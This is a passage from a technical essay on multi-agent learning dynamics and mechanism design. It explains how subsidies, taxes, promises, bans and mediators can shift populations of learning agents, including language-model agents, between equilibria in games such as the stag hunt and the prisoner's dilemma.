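It then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature near zero it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at a very high temperature it chooses almost at random. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out how such learners move. With the payoffs of the stag hunt, their equation becomes

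d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)[3*p* − 2 − *T* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))].

The added term pulls *p* towards one half, and at *T* = 0 the equation reduces to replicator dynamics. Setting the bracket to zero gives the resting points.

| Temperature | Tipping threshold | Share hunting once hunting is established |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 94% |
| above about 0.32 | none | hunting doesn't last |

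Exploration discourages hunting because a hunter whose partner experiments with gathering gets nothing. As the temperature rises past 0.32, the share of hunters falls abruptly from about 88% to about 0.2%, and lowering the temperature again doesn't bring hunting back. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) describes the same kind of abrupt loss in coordination games, where a steward could also adjust the temperature to change the outcome. But exploration also keeps habits from strengthening indefinitely. At a temperature of 0.2, about one choice in 22,000 is still a hunt, however long the population has gathered.

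Economists call these resting points quantal response equilibria. According to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), the learning rule is also called experience-weighted attraction. It may describe monkeys and people as well as software, since Kianercy and Galstyan cite experiments in which it fitted their choices. But the equation assumes that a learner samples every action often enough to keep all its estimates current. A real Q-learner seldom tries an action with a low estimated value, so its estimate for hunting can stay low for some time after hunting has become worthwhile.

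### No-regret learning

Regret compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned from its best single action throughout. If *u*ₜ(*a*) is the payoff that action *a* would have brought in round *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action the learner took, its regret after *n* rounds is

*R*ₙ = maxₐ Σ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

A no-regret learner's average regret, *R*ₙ/*n*, shrinks to zero whatever the other agents do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, treats this as a weak form of rationality that suits the software that sellers now use in online marketplaces. No-regret learning requires no knowledge of the game or the other players.

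One such algorithm, exponential weights, chooses each action with probability proportional to (1 + *ε*)^(*U*/*h*), where *U* is the total the action would have earned so far, *h* is the largest possible payoff and *ε* sets the learning speed. The learner must therefore find out after each round what the actions it didn't take would have earned. With *k* actions and a well-chosen *ε*, average regret after *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*). In the stag hunt, this bound is 0.083 per round after 10,000 rounds.

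For small *ε*, exponential weights behaves like slowed-down replicator dynamics, with the same threshold of 2/3. New learners give both actions equal weight, so their population starts at 50% hunters, below the threshold, and drifts to gathering. With *ε* tuned for 10,000 rounds, hunting falls to 1% after about 2,000 rounds. The learners all meet the no-regret guarantee but still end up at the worse equilibrium.

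The guarantee does not ensure that play settles. Suppose two agents hunt together on odd days and gather together on even days, earning 3.5 each on average. Against the same partner, always gathering would have earned 3 and always hunting 2.5, so neither has any regret, yet their behaviour changes every day. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) defines as a distribution of joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. A steward who saw only the average, 50% hunting, would not see that the two agents switch together each day.

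Small differences between no-regret algorithms can greatly affect how long players take to reach an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, studied regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. They built two-player games with identical interests in which average regret falls at the usual rate, but the players take exponentially long to get near a Nash equilibrium. The one good action has accumulated so much negative regret that neither player tries it until its total rises above zero. Resetting negative totals to zero every round removes this delay.

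Long memory can cause problems in other games too. Cai and Kroer (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved that algorithms that forget the past slowly can stay far from equilibrium for arbitrarily long, even in games with two players and two actions. The proof uses games of pure conflict, so it doesn't carry over directly to the stag hunt.

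Language models fit the no-regret description only in part. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested the models then available and found that regret grew more slowly than time in many settings but not all. A steward would have to repeat such a test on the agents in use.

### Two learners and a resource that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues worked through an example in which the map of equilibria depends on how much the agents care about the future. Two learning agents share a resource. While the resource prospers, each decides whether to contribute 5 to a common pot, which grows by 20% before the two divide it equally. Each gains 1 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that agent loses 2 and the other gains 3.

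Each learner who holds back adds 0.1 to the chance that the resource collapses in that step, which is the collapse parameter of 0.2 divided between the two learners. After a collapse, both lose 5 per step. The resource has a 0.01 chance of recovering in each step, so a collapse lasts 100 steps on average.

The discount factor is the weight a learner gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Against a contributor, holding back earns 2.2 on average in the current step, even allowing for the risk of collapse, while contributing earns 1. A learner therefore has reason to contribute only if it gives enough weight to the long aftermath of a collapse.

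Barfuss and colleagues ran the learning process from 250 random starting points at each discount factor. Below about 0.7 the learners always ended up defecting, and above about 0.85 they always cooperated. In between, both outcomes were stable. The payoffs imply that to end up cooperating, two learners with the same initial habits must start out cooperating more than about 85% of the time at a discount factor of 0.70, 62% at 0.75, 40% at 0.80 and 21% at 0.85.

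Cooperation remains an equilibrium down to about 0.67, and defection remains one up to about 0.91. The reported limits are therefore roughly where one equilibrium's basin of attraction has become small, before that equilibrium disappears.

The researchers then changed the discount factor while the learners kept learning, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.005 and then lowering it again. The learners defected until the discount factor reached about 0.83, when they suddenly switched to cooperation. On the way down, they kept cooperating until about 0.70. Between those two values, identical learners with identical payoffs either cooperated or defected, depending on the discount factor's earlier values. A steward with a limited budget hopes to find this kind of hysteresis, because cooperation continues after the discount factor is raised above 0.83 for a while and then returned to 0.75.

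The tipping values also depend on how much the learners explore. Learners that never explored would have become so fixed in defection that no change in the discount factor could move them. Barfuss therefore used learners that keep exploring, and chose the amount of exploration by trial and error. Because they explore, these learners leave defection at a discount factor of 0.83, well before defection stops being an equilibrium.

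### Slowing down near a threshold

Learning takes longest near a threshold. In the shared-resource example, with a discount factor of 0.75, pairs that started close to the boundary took up to ten times as long to settle as pairs that started far from it. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It happens because the two actions yield almost the same reward there, so the learners have little reason to favor either one.

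Slow learning can look like convergence. In two of the runs, one learner began by contributing 95% of the time and the other about 16.476%, with the second learner's starting rate differing by only 0.00003 percentage points between the runs. Both runs appeared to have converged after about 180 steps, with each learner contributing about 62% of the time, and they stayed there for more than 200 further steps. Then one pair moved to full cooperation and the other to full defection.

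In the stag hunt, too, slow change near the threshold can be mistaken for convergence. Under replicator dynamics, every tenfold reduction in the starting distance from the threshold adds about 3.5 units to the time the population takes to move away. An observer who declared convergence once the share of hunters changed by less than 0.01 percentage points per unit of time would accept 66.66% hunters as a final result, although that population is moving toward gathering. A better test is to nudge the population in each direction. If the nudges fade, it is at a stable equilibrium, and if they grow, it is at a threshold. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that researchers in an earlier study made the opposite mistake and took slow convergence for endless cycling.

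Slower recovery from disturbances can also warn of a coming change. Suppose Q-learners with a learning rate *α* of 0.1 have settled on hunting, and their temperature slowly rises. At a temperature of 0.2, a small disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in about 11 learning steps. At 0.3 this takes about 24 steps, and at 0.32, just short of collapse, about 96. Over the same range, the share of hunters falls only from 99% to 89%, so recovery time is a much clearer signal.

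Barfuss and colleagues suggest using such early-warning indicators in collective learning but did not test them. The signal depends on the population approaching a threshold gradually, and a sudden shock can push the population across without warning. Recovery also slows if the agents simply learn more slowly, as many algorithms are designed to do with experience.

A steward trying to cross a threshold will see the same slowing when approaching it from the other side. Progress may stall as the share of hunters nears two thirds, just when the intervention is closest to success. If the steward mistakes the stall for failure and stops, the population slides back.

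### Estimating the basins

A steward who has a model of the payoffs and the learning rule can simulate learning from many random starting points and count how many runs end at each equilibrium. For two replicator learners in the stag hunt, the hunting equilibrium's basin holds 26% of the starting points, and an estimate from 250 runs would typically fall between 21% and 32%. If none of the 250 runs reaches a particular equilibrium, its basin could still hold about 1% of the starting points.

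More runs reduce this sampling error, but they can't correct a wrong learning rule or unrealistic starting points. For example, if both learners always start by hunting less than half the time, no pair reaches hunting. The number of possible starting points also grows very quickly with the number of distinct agents. Simulation is sometimes unnecessary when the game has a special structure. For a central agent that plays a coordination game with each of several others, Panageas and Piliouras gave a procedure that predicts the final equilibrium directly from the starting point.

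A steward could run small trial interventions without a model of the whole system, for example by paying a few gatherers to hunt and comparing what the two actions earn. In the stag hunt, hunting earns 1.85 less than gathering when 5% of the population hunts and 1.70 less when 10% does. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 67%, which is the threshold. But an error of 0.05 in the second measurement would change the estimate to 51% or 98%, depending on the direction of the error. The extrapolation also fails if the payoff advantage doesn't rise in a straight line.

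An outside actor could observe the threshold directly by pushing a separate group, such as one town, across it in a trial. But the town may not resemble the rest of the population, and because of hysteresis, its members may not return to their earlier behavior when the trial ends. Geng and colleagues found that in networks of slow Q-learners, the shared environment settles quickly while the agents' estimates keep changing. A short trial could therefore capture the effect on the environment but miss most of the learning. Trials also show only how agents respond, not what they want.

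Many real settings have too many possible behaviours for either method. Empirical game-theoretic analysis reduces such a setting to a small game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys its uses, from auctions to cyber-security, and *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) sets out the steps. The analyst picks a few salient strategies, simulates combinations of them and uses the average results as payoffs. After solving this small game, the analyst adds strategies that the solution suggests and repeats the process. To estimate basins, the analyst must then apply a learning rule to the finished game.

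Mapping the equilibria takes much more work as the number of strategies grows. Ten interchangeable agents can form 1,001 combinations with five strategies and 92,378 with ten. Errors in the payoffs also move the thresholds. If a simulation estimated the payoff from hunting together at 4.8 instead of 5, the threshold in the stag hunt would appear to be 71%.

Leaving out a strategy can distort the analysis more than a measurement error. Barfuss gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can also walk away and collect a pot of gold worth more than any other payoff. Both players take the gold, so the dilemma disappears. An analyst who simulated only cooperation and defection would map a conflict that doesn't exist. Averaging can also hide differences between situations, such as whether a resource is prosperous or degraded, so Barfuss suggests keeping a few important states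 in the reduced game.

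## Choosing between a permanent rule and a temporary intervention

A steward who has mapped the equilibria can work out how long an intervention has to last by checking whether the target would still be an equilibrium once support ends. If it would, a temporary push may be enough. If not, self-interested agents will drift away from it when the support stops, and only a permanent rule can keep them there.

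### A subsidy in two games

The prisoner's dilemma fails this test. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation among language models, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Suppose defecting is better than cooperating by 1, and a steward pays 1.5 to everyone who cooperates. Cooperating is then better by 0.5, so it spreads. When the payments stop, defecting is better by 1 again, and under replicator dynamics a population with 99% cooperators falls to 1% in about 9 units of time. Paying for longer only postpones the collapse, by half a unit for each extra unit of subsidized time, because cooperation declines twice as fast without the subsidy as it grew with it.

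In the stag hunt, a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect. A payment of more than 2 per hunt makes hunting the better choice even when everyone else gathers. Once more than two thirds of the population hunts, the steward can stop paying and hunting will continue to spread.

The steward must apply the test to the game as the agents play it. Hunting together is always a Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt, but Q-learners with a temperature above about 0.32 don't sustain it, so a temporary subsidy would fail with them too.

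### Rules that create a second equilibrium

A permanent rule can also make a temporary push possible where it would otherwise fail. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma the same two agents play again with probability 0.6. They play 2.5 rounds on average and never know which will be the last. Some agents always defect, while others cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good. Call the second kind conditional cooperators. Over the whole encounter, the average totals are:

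| Own strategy | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 5 | 1.5 |
| Always defecting | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Conditional cooperation is now an equilibrium, and so is universal defection. If a share *q* of the population cooperates conditionally, a conditional cooperator earns 1.5*q* − 1 more than a defector, which is positive only when *q* is above two thirds. This is the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Raising the probability of another round to 0.8 lowers the threshold to one quarter, but the cooperative equilibrium disappears if the probability is below 0.5. A platform could therefore keep a permanent rule that partners usually meet again, and use a short subsidy to raise the share of conditional cooperators above the threshold.

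Reputation can also support cooperation when partners change, provided that agents can see how a new partner treated others. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support cooperation between rational agents. Under any of the four, agents can reach in equilibrium any outcome that gives all of them more than an equilibrium of the original game does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. In experiments with six language models, all of which defected in the unmodified dilemmas, repetition produced cooperation, but far less when partners varied. When agents are software, using reputation also requires someone to decide whether a copied agent inherits the original's record. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) leaves this question open.

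### Designing rules without knowing what people want

Permanent rules are the subject of mechanism design. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory, because the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it. The main difficulty is that the best outcome usually depends on the agents' private information, which they may gain by misreporting.

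Suppose a platform could build a shared tool at a cost of 12, and its three members value the tool at 6, 5 and 4. The tool is worth building, since the values add up to 15, but the platform doesn't know them. If it charged members in proportion to the values they reported, each would be tempted to report less than their true value.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a fee that removes the temptation. The platform builds the tool if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and charges each member the cost minus the other members' reported values. With honest reports, the fees are 3, 2 and 1. The first member's report affects whether the platform builds the tool, but not that member's fee of 3. The member wants the tool built exactly when the tool is worth more than 3 to it, and an honest report gets the tool built in exactly those cases.

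A rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is in every participant's interest. Here, the incentive-compatible fees bring in only 6 of the 12 that the tool costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) calls this failure to balance the budget the method's main drawback. It also reports that if participation is voluntary and a project needs unanimous agreement, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. English villages, for example, drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity.

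The revelation principle makes the search for a good rule much easier. Whatever outcome agents reach in equilibrium under a complicated rule, they can also reach under a rule that asks for their private information and makes honesty an equilibrium. Suppose an agent with private information *t* sends the message *m*(*t*) under the complicated rule. The designer can instead ask for *t* and send *m*(*t*) on the agent's behalf. If the agent could gain by falsely reporting *t*′, it could already have gained by sending *m*(*t*′) under the original rule, so the agents' original behavior would not have been an equilibrium.

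### One good equilibrium or only good ones

A rule built on the revelation principle makes honesty an equilibrium, but it may also have other equilibria with worse outcomes. Suppose the steward of the lock-in game held a vote and imposed the new technology only if everyone voted for it. Everyone voting for the new technology is an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting for the old one, because no single player can change the result by switching their vote.

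If the steward instead draws one vote at random and follows it, any vote may decide the outcome. Every member then does best to ask for the new technology, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. Economists call this full implementation, meaning that every equilibrium of the rule gives a desired outcome.

In an example from Maskin's lecture, the designer doesn't know which outcome is right. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both know which of two states they are in, but the authority does not.

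| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

If the authority asked both Alice and Bob for the state and tossed a coin between oil and gas when they disagreed, it would choose the right fuel only half the time. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always answer "2", while Bob would always answer "1".

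Maskin's solution changes what happens when the answers differ. The authority chooses nuclear power if Alice answers "2" and Bob "1", and coal if Alice answers "1" and Bob "2". In state 1, Bob's best answer is now "1" whatever Alice says, and Alice also answers "1" because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice's best answer is "2" whatever Bob says, and Bob also answers "2" because he prefers gas to nuclear power. Each state has a single equilibrium, which gives the right fuel.

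Some goals can't be achieved by any such rule. Suppose oil is the right outcome in one state of the world, and in a second state nobody likes oil any less compared with the alternatives. The equilibrium behaviour that led to oil in the first state is still an equilibrium in the second, since nobody has a new reason to depart from it. A goal that excludes oil in the second state therefore can't be fully implemented, as Maskin proved.

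Full implementation connects mechanism design to stewardship because a rule with only good equilibria leaves learners no bad one to get stuck in. If a rule guarantees only that one of several equilibria is good, a steward still has to move the agents to it. But the designers in these examples choose the outcome themselves after the agents report, whereas many stewards can only change payoffs.

### Taxes equal to the harm done to others

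Agents often leave a good outcome because they ignore how their actions affect others. Economists call these effects externalities, and a tax equal to the harm is called a Pigouvian tax. In a prisoner's dilemma where a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 2, a tax of 2 on defecting makes cooperating better by 1. Everyone then cooperates and nobody pays the tax, but it must stay in force because cooperation is not an equilibrium without it.

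The right tax is harder to find when the harm a person causes depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose a share *x* of drivers takes road A, which takes 10 + 40*x* minutes, and the rest take road B, which takes 40 + 10(1 − *x*). Without tolls, 80% of drivers choose A and every trip takes 42 minutes. An even split would reduce the average to 37.5. Each added driver on A delays the others by a total of 40*x* minutes, and each added driver on B by 10(1 − *x*). At an even split, the tolls should therefore be worth 20 minutes on A and 5 on B. Travel time and toll then add up to the equivalent of 50 minutes on either road, up from 42 without tolls, so drivers benefit only if the steward returns the revenue to them.

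A steward who measured the harm before introducing tolls would find 32 on A and 2 on B. Tolls fixed at those levels would leave only 20% of drivers on A, and the average trip would again take 42 minutes.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, avoid this error by adjusting each toll *p* gradually. At every step the steward measures the current harm *e* and moves the toll a fraction *β* of the way towards it:

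*p* ← *p* + *β*(*e* − *p*).

If *β* is 0.1 and drivers settle between updates, the difference between the two tolls reaches 13.4 minutes after ten updates and approaches the correct 15. When the process comes to rest, the agents are responding as well as they can to tolls that equal the harm the agents do. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that this outcome is socially optimal. The tolls have to change more slowly than the agents learn. The proof also assumes that each set of tolls leads to only one equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the stag hunt or the lock-in game.

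A tax equal to the current harm has opposite results in those two games. A hunter benefits its partner by 5 if the partner hunts and by 2 if the partner gathers. Paying hunters for this benefit raises the advantage of hunting from 3*p* − 2 to 6*p*, where *p* is the share of hunters, so hunting spreads from any starting point with at least a few hunters. In the lock-in game, the first member to adopt the new technology reduces its partner's payoff by 1. Charging for current harm changes the old technology's advantage from 3*x* − 2 to 6*x* − 4, where *x* is the share using the old technology, so the threshold stays at two thirds. The tax also penalizes the first users of the better technology.

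William Sandholm proposed continuously updated taxes of this kind for large populations. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018), they lead to the optimum from any start when agents' choices harm one another, as in ordinary congestion. In *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021), simulations of 1,000 passengers facing an exact tax ended, depending on the starting point, either at the optimum, where everyone used a shared service, or at a stable equilibrium where only 6% did. Fujishima found in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) that even with congestion, taxing the current harm can leave a second, worse equilibrium when drivers value their time differently. Fujishima's alternative sets each toll as if the mix of drivers on that road were already the best one. In a simple network with two groups of drivers, this leads to the optimum from any start.

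A similar remedy for the lock-in game is to tax the harm that the old technology would do at the target. When everyone else has switched, a remaining user of the old technology reduces its partner's payoff by 2. A fixed tax of 2 makes the new technology the better choice whatever share of users has switched, and the steward can remove the tax after the switch because the target passes the test. However, the steward has to know the best outcome in advance. In a comparison of road tolls, *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) notes that fixed tolls aimed at a state that is only locally best will hold traffic there.

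### Promises that cost nothing to keep

Many stewards can't tax. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011; first published in 2004) studied an outsider who can only promise payments, and can't tax agents, forbid actions or change the rules. They assumed that the agents believe the promises, that the outsider can see what the agents do, and that no agent uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better.

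Let *z* be the target and *U*ᵢ the payoff of agent *i*. The least that the outsider must actually pay to secure the target is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)],

where *x* is any strategy open to agent *i*, and *z*₋ᵢ means that the others keep to the target. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by leaving the target alone. The total is zero exactly when the target is an equilibrium, which is the same condition as for a temporary intervention. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator could gain 1 by defecting, so securing cooperation costs 2 per pair in every round. In the stag hunt, it costs nothing.

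To get both agents to hunt, the steward promises 3 to any hunter whose partner gathers. Hunting then earns more than gathering whatever the partner does (5 rather than 4 if the partner hunts, 3 rather than 2 if the partner gathers). Both agents hunt, so the steward never has to pay.

An outsider can also use promises to determine which of two equilibria the agents reach. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, an agent alone on a fast server gets 6, an agent alone on a slow one gets 4, and sharing a server halves the payoff. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both use the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both use the slow one. The first agent now does best on the fast server and the second on the slow one, whatever the other does. Because they use different servers, the outsider pays neither of them, but it has in effect decided that the first agent gets 6 and the second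 gets 4.

The method can fail when agents have private information. In another of their examples, the promise for one action would have to be at least 7 higher than the promise for the other action in one state, but at least 1 lower in another state. The outsider sees only the action, not the state, so no promise works in both.

A promise that never has to be paid also requires agents who can reason about payments they have never received. A learner that relies on its own experience discovers the payment only by hunting, being paired with a gatherer and receiving the 3. If 1% of a population of replicator learners hunt at first, the steward would pay out about 2 per member of the population before hunting could sustain itself. An exponential-weights learner needs less experience, provided that the payoff it is shown for the action it didn't take includes the promised payment. For no-regret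 learners, the steward can also let the payments shrink over time. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (2023) accordingly replaces the single round of *K-Implementation* with a step-by-step move to the target at the lowest total cost.

### Taxing the bad action or removing it

A steward with more power may be able to remove the bad action. *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) compares this with a tax in a model where agents choose with some randomness and lose *κ* in payoff whenever they depart from the old action. With the payoffs of the lock-in game, the tax at which agents choose each action half the time is *κ* − 1/2.

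For example, if *κ* is 1 and the temperature is 1, about 80% use the old technology without a tax, 50% with a tax of 0.5, and 20% with a tax of 1. A ban reduces its use to zero at once, whatever the switching cost. In the model, a ban therefore gives higher welfare than any finite tax if the new equilibrium is better for everyone.

That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues consider only cases with a single equilibrium, which in the lock-in game means a temperature above 0.75. Agents that explore this much have no second equilibrium to get stuck in. If they nearly always chose the action with the higher payoff and all started with the old technology, the tax would have to exceed *κ* + 1, which is 2 in the example, instead of 0.5. The welfare comparison also leaves out the switching cost. If each use of the new technology cost 1, each user would get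 2 − 1 = 1 after the ban, no more than before.

A ban spares the steward from working out how large a tax must be. Whether the ban has to be permanent depends on the same test as before. A ban on the old technology can end once everyone has switched, unless the switching cost persists and leads them to switch back. A ban on defecting in the prisoner's dilemma has to be permanent.

### Standing mediators for AI agents

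Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that mediators should guide how companies and other stakeholders design their AI agents. A mediator might be a platform that restricts tools, offers payments, recommends actions or controls information. In their main example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also shift bargaining power in its favor by adding a tool that looks up market prices.

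In the only equilibrium, both parties choose cheap models and the tool is in use, and each party gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the parties still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Since the original game has no other equilibrium, a temporary ban would have no lasting effect.

The ban also leaves the second party 0.05 worse off. A gentler solution, based on the formula from *K-Implementation*, is to leave the tool available and pay the second party not to use it. The second party could gain only 0.05 by using the tool, so a payment of just over 0.05 per negotiation would be enough. The first party gains 0.72 and could easily fund the payment.

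A mediator can also share out the benefits of coordination. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents must use the same communication format, but one format gives them 5 and 3 and the other gives them 3 and 5. A fixed convention would favour one agent every time. If a mediator instead tosses a coin to choose which format to recommend to both, each agent gets an average of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

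In the prisoner's dilemma, agents could delegate their decisions to a mediator whose published plan is to cooperate for both if both delegate, and to defect for an agent who delegates alone. An agent whose partner delegates then earns 2 by delegating too, rather than 1 by defecting, and if the partner doesn't delegate, delegating is no worse than defecting. A contract could have the same effect by making a defector pay a cooperating partner more than 1. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation were the most effective of their four mechanisms at producing cooperation between capable language models. Cooperation under the mechanisms increased further in their simulation of selection for self-interest, where more successful models spread through the population.

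Critics could reply that markets correct themselves and that a badly designed mediator may suppress useful innovation. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that not every interaction needs a mediator and call for ways to identify those that do. The test for a temporary intervention helps with this, since a permanent mediator is hard to justify when a brief intervention would leave the agents at the same outcome.

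| Situation | Suitable intervention | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a stable equilibrium, and agents learn from experience | A subsidy, tax or ban that moves them past the threshold | Until the target sustains itself |
| The target is an equilibrium, and agents understand and believe promises | A promise to compensate those whose partners don't follow | Until everyone expects the target; normally unpaid |
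| The target is not an equilibrium, but repetition or reputation would make it one | A rule on rematching or records, plus a push if needed | The rule permanently, the push briefly |
| The target is not an equilibrium, and the steward can measure the harm or remove the action | A tax or ban | Permanently |
| The best outcome depends on private information | A mechanism, preferably one with only good equilibria | As long as the choice recurs |
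| The target needs conditional or coordinated choices every time | A standing mediator or contract | Permanently |

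## Changing everyone's payoffs for a time

A steward can move a population out of a bad equilibrium by temporarily taxing all payoffs at the same rate, without rewarding the target action. The tax doesn't change which action pays more, but it shrinks the difference, so agents try the worse-paying action more often. Some equilibria don't persist when agents explore that much, so the population may be at a different one when the tax ends.

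### How a tax raises the temperature

Consider the Q-learners described earlier, who choose each action with probability proportional to e^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is what the action earns and *T* is the temperature. If the steward takes a share *t* of every payoff, the agent keeps (1 − *t*)*u*, and the exponent becomes

(1 − *t*)*u*/*T* = *u* ÷ [*T*/(1 − *t*)].

A taxed agent with temperature *T* therefore behaves like an untaxed agent with temperature *T*/(1 − *t*). A tax of 50% doubles the temperature and a tax of 75% quadruples it. For example, an untaxed agent with temperature 0.16 that can earn 1 from one action and 0 from another picks the better action 99.8% of the time. Under a 75% tax, it does so 83% of the time.

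Such learners come to rest at a quantal response equilibrium. This is a pattern of behaviour in which every agent chooses each action *a* with probability

e^(*u*ₐ/*T*) ÷ Σ_b e^(*u*_b/*T*),

where *u*ₐ is what action *a* earns on average given how the others actually behave, mistakes included. At a temperature of zero this is an ordinary equilibrium. According to Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995, and it fitted experiments in which people departed from standard equilibrium play.

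*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* reports that any game with finitely many agents and actions has just one quantal response equilibrium when the temperature is high enough. A heavy enough tax can therefore always leave a population with a single equilibrium, but the steward can't choose which one.

### Freeing the lock-in game

In the lock-in game, let *x* again be the share using the old technology, which beats the new one by 3*x* − 2. A quantal response equilibrium then has to satisfy

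*T* ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = 3*x* − 2.

At a low temperature, this equation has three solutions. One is close to 1, where nearly everyone uses the old technology, and another is close to 0. The solution between them is the tipping threshold. As the temperature rises, the highest solution falls and the threshold rises until they meet.

At equilibrium, the temperature equals (3*x* − 2)/ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Between *x* = 2/3 and *x* = 1, this expression peaks at 0.32, when *x* is about 88%, and the two equilibria meet there. At any higher temperature, the old-technology equilibrium no longer exists, and the only remaining solution is an *x* of about 0.2%. Mathematicians call the disappearance of two merging equilibria a saddle-node bifurcation or fold catastrophe.

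The tax must therefore raise the temperature above 0.32. This requires a tax of about 50% if the agents' own temperature is 0.16, and about 75% if it is 0.08. The table shows what happens to a population with a temperature of 0.16 as the steward slowly raises the tax and then removes it.

| Tax rate | Effective temperature | Share using the old technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 99.3% |
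| 40% | 0.27 | 96.7% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 51% | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 0% again | 0.16 | below 0.001% |

The tax has almost no effect until it reaches 50%, and raising it to 51% then moves nearly the whole population to the new technology. The population stays with the new technology after the tax ends because the share still using the old one is far below the threshold, which is about 72% at a temperature of 0.16.

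Hill climbing explains why the old technology gives way and the new one doesn't. Without exploration, learners in this game move uphill on the curve 3*x*²/2 − 2*x*, whose slope is 3*x* − 2. The curve has a peak of height 0 at *x* = 0 and a lower peak of height −1/2 at *x* = 1. Exploration adds to this curve *T* times the entropy of the population's choices, a measure of randomness that is greatest at an even split. The entropy term pulls both peaks towards the middle, and as *T* rises, the lower peak disappears first.

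### Why the same tax can only harm the stag hunt

The stag hunt has the same equation, with *x* as the share of hunters, but hunting is now the lower peak. If the hunters' own temperature is 0.16, a 51% tax is enough to cause the lasting collapse of hunting described earlier, and each pair's total payoff falls from 10 to 4. A government that introduced such a tax only to raise revenue would do the same damage.

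The tax can't move a population from gathering to hunting either. A higher temperature produces more hunters, but never as many as half. At exactly one half, the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is −1/2, so the population can't settle there at any temperature. Hunting sustains itself only when more than two thirds of the population hunts, so the population goes back to gathering when the tax ends.

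In a symmetric two-action game, then, a temporary uniform tax favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not that equilibrium is the better one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* shows that when two learners have aligned interests, enough exploration by only one of them leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose one hunter always picks the better-paying action and the steward taxes the other. Once the taxed hunter's temperature exceeds about 1.44, it hunts less than two thirds of the time even with a reliable partner, so the partner does better to gather. The same paper proves that a period of exploration can multiply or divide the agents' payoffs by any factor, depending on the game.

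A uniform subsidy instead lowers the effective temperature. If a steward doubled every payoff, hunters with a temperature of 0.4, who can't normally sustain hunting, would behave as though it were 0.2, and about 99% of them could keep hunting. But the subsidy would have to stay in place, and gatherers would still need a push to start hunting.

### Taxing players at different rates

A steward who can tax each player separately has more options. In *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games* (2012), Wolpert, Harré and colleagues studied taxes that rise and fall so slowly that the players are always at a quantal response equilibrium. Their main example is the battle of the sexes, in which two players, Row and Column, want to coordinate but disagree about how. If both choose the first action, Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If both choose the second, these payoffs are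 swapped. If their choices don't match, both get 0.

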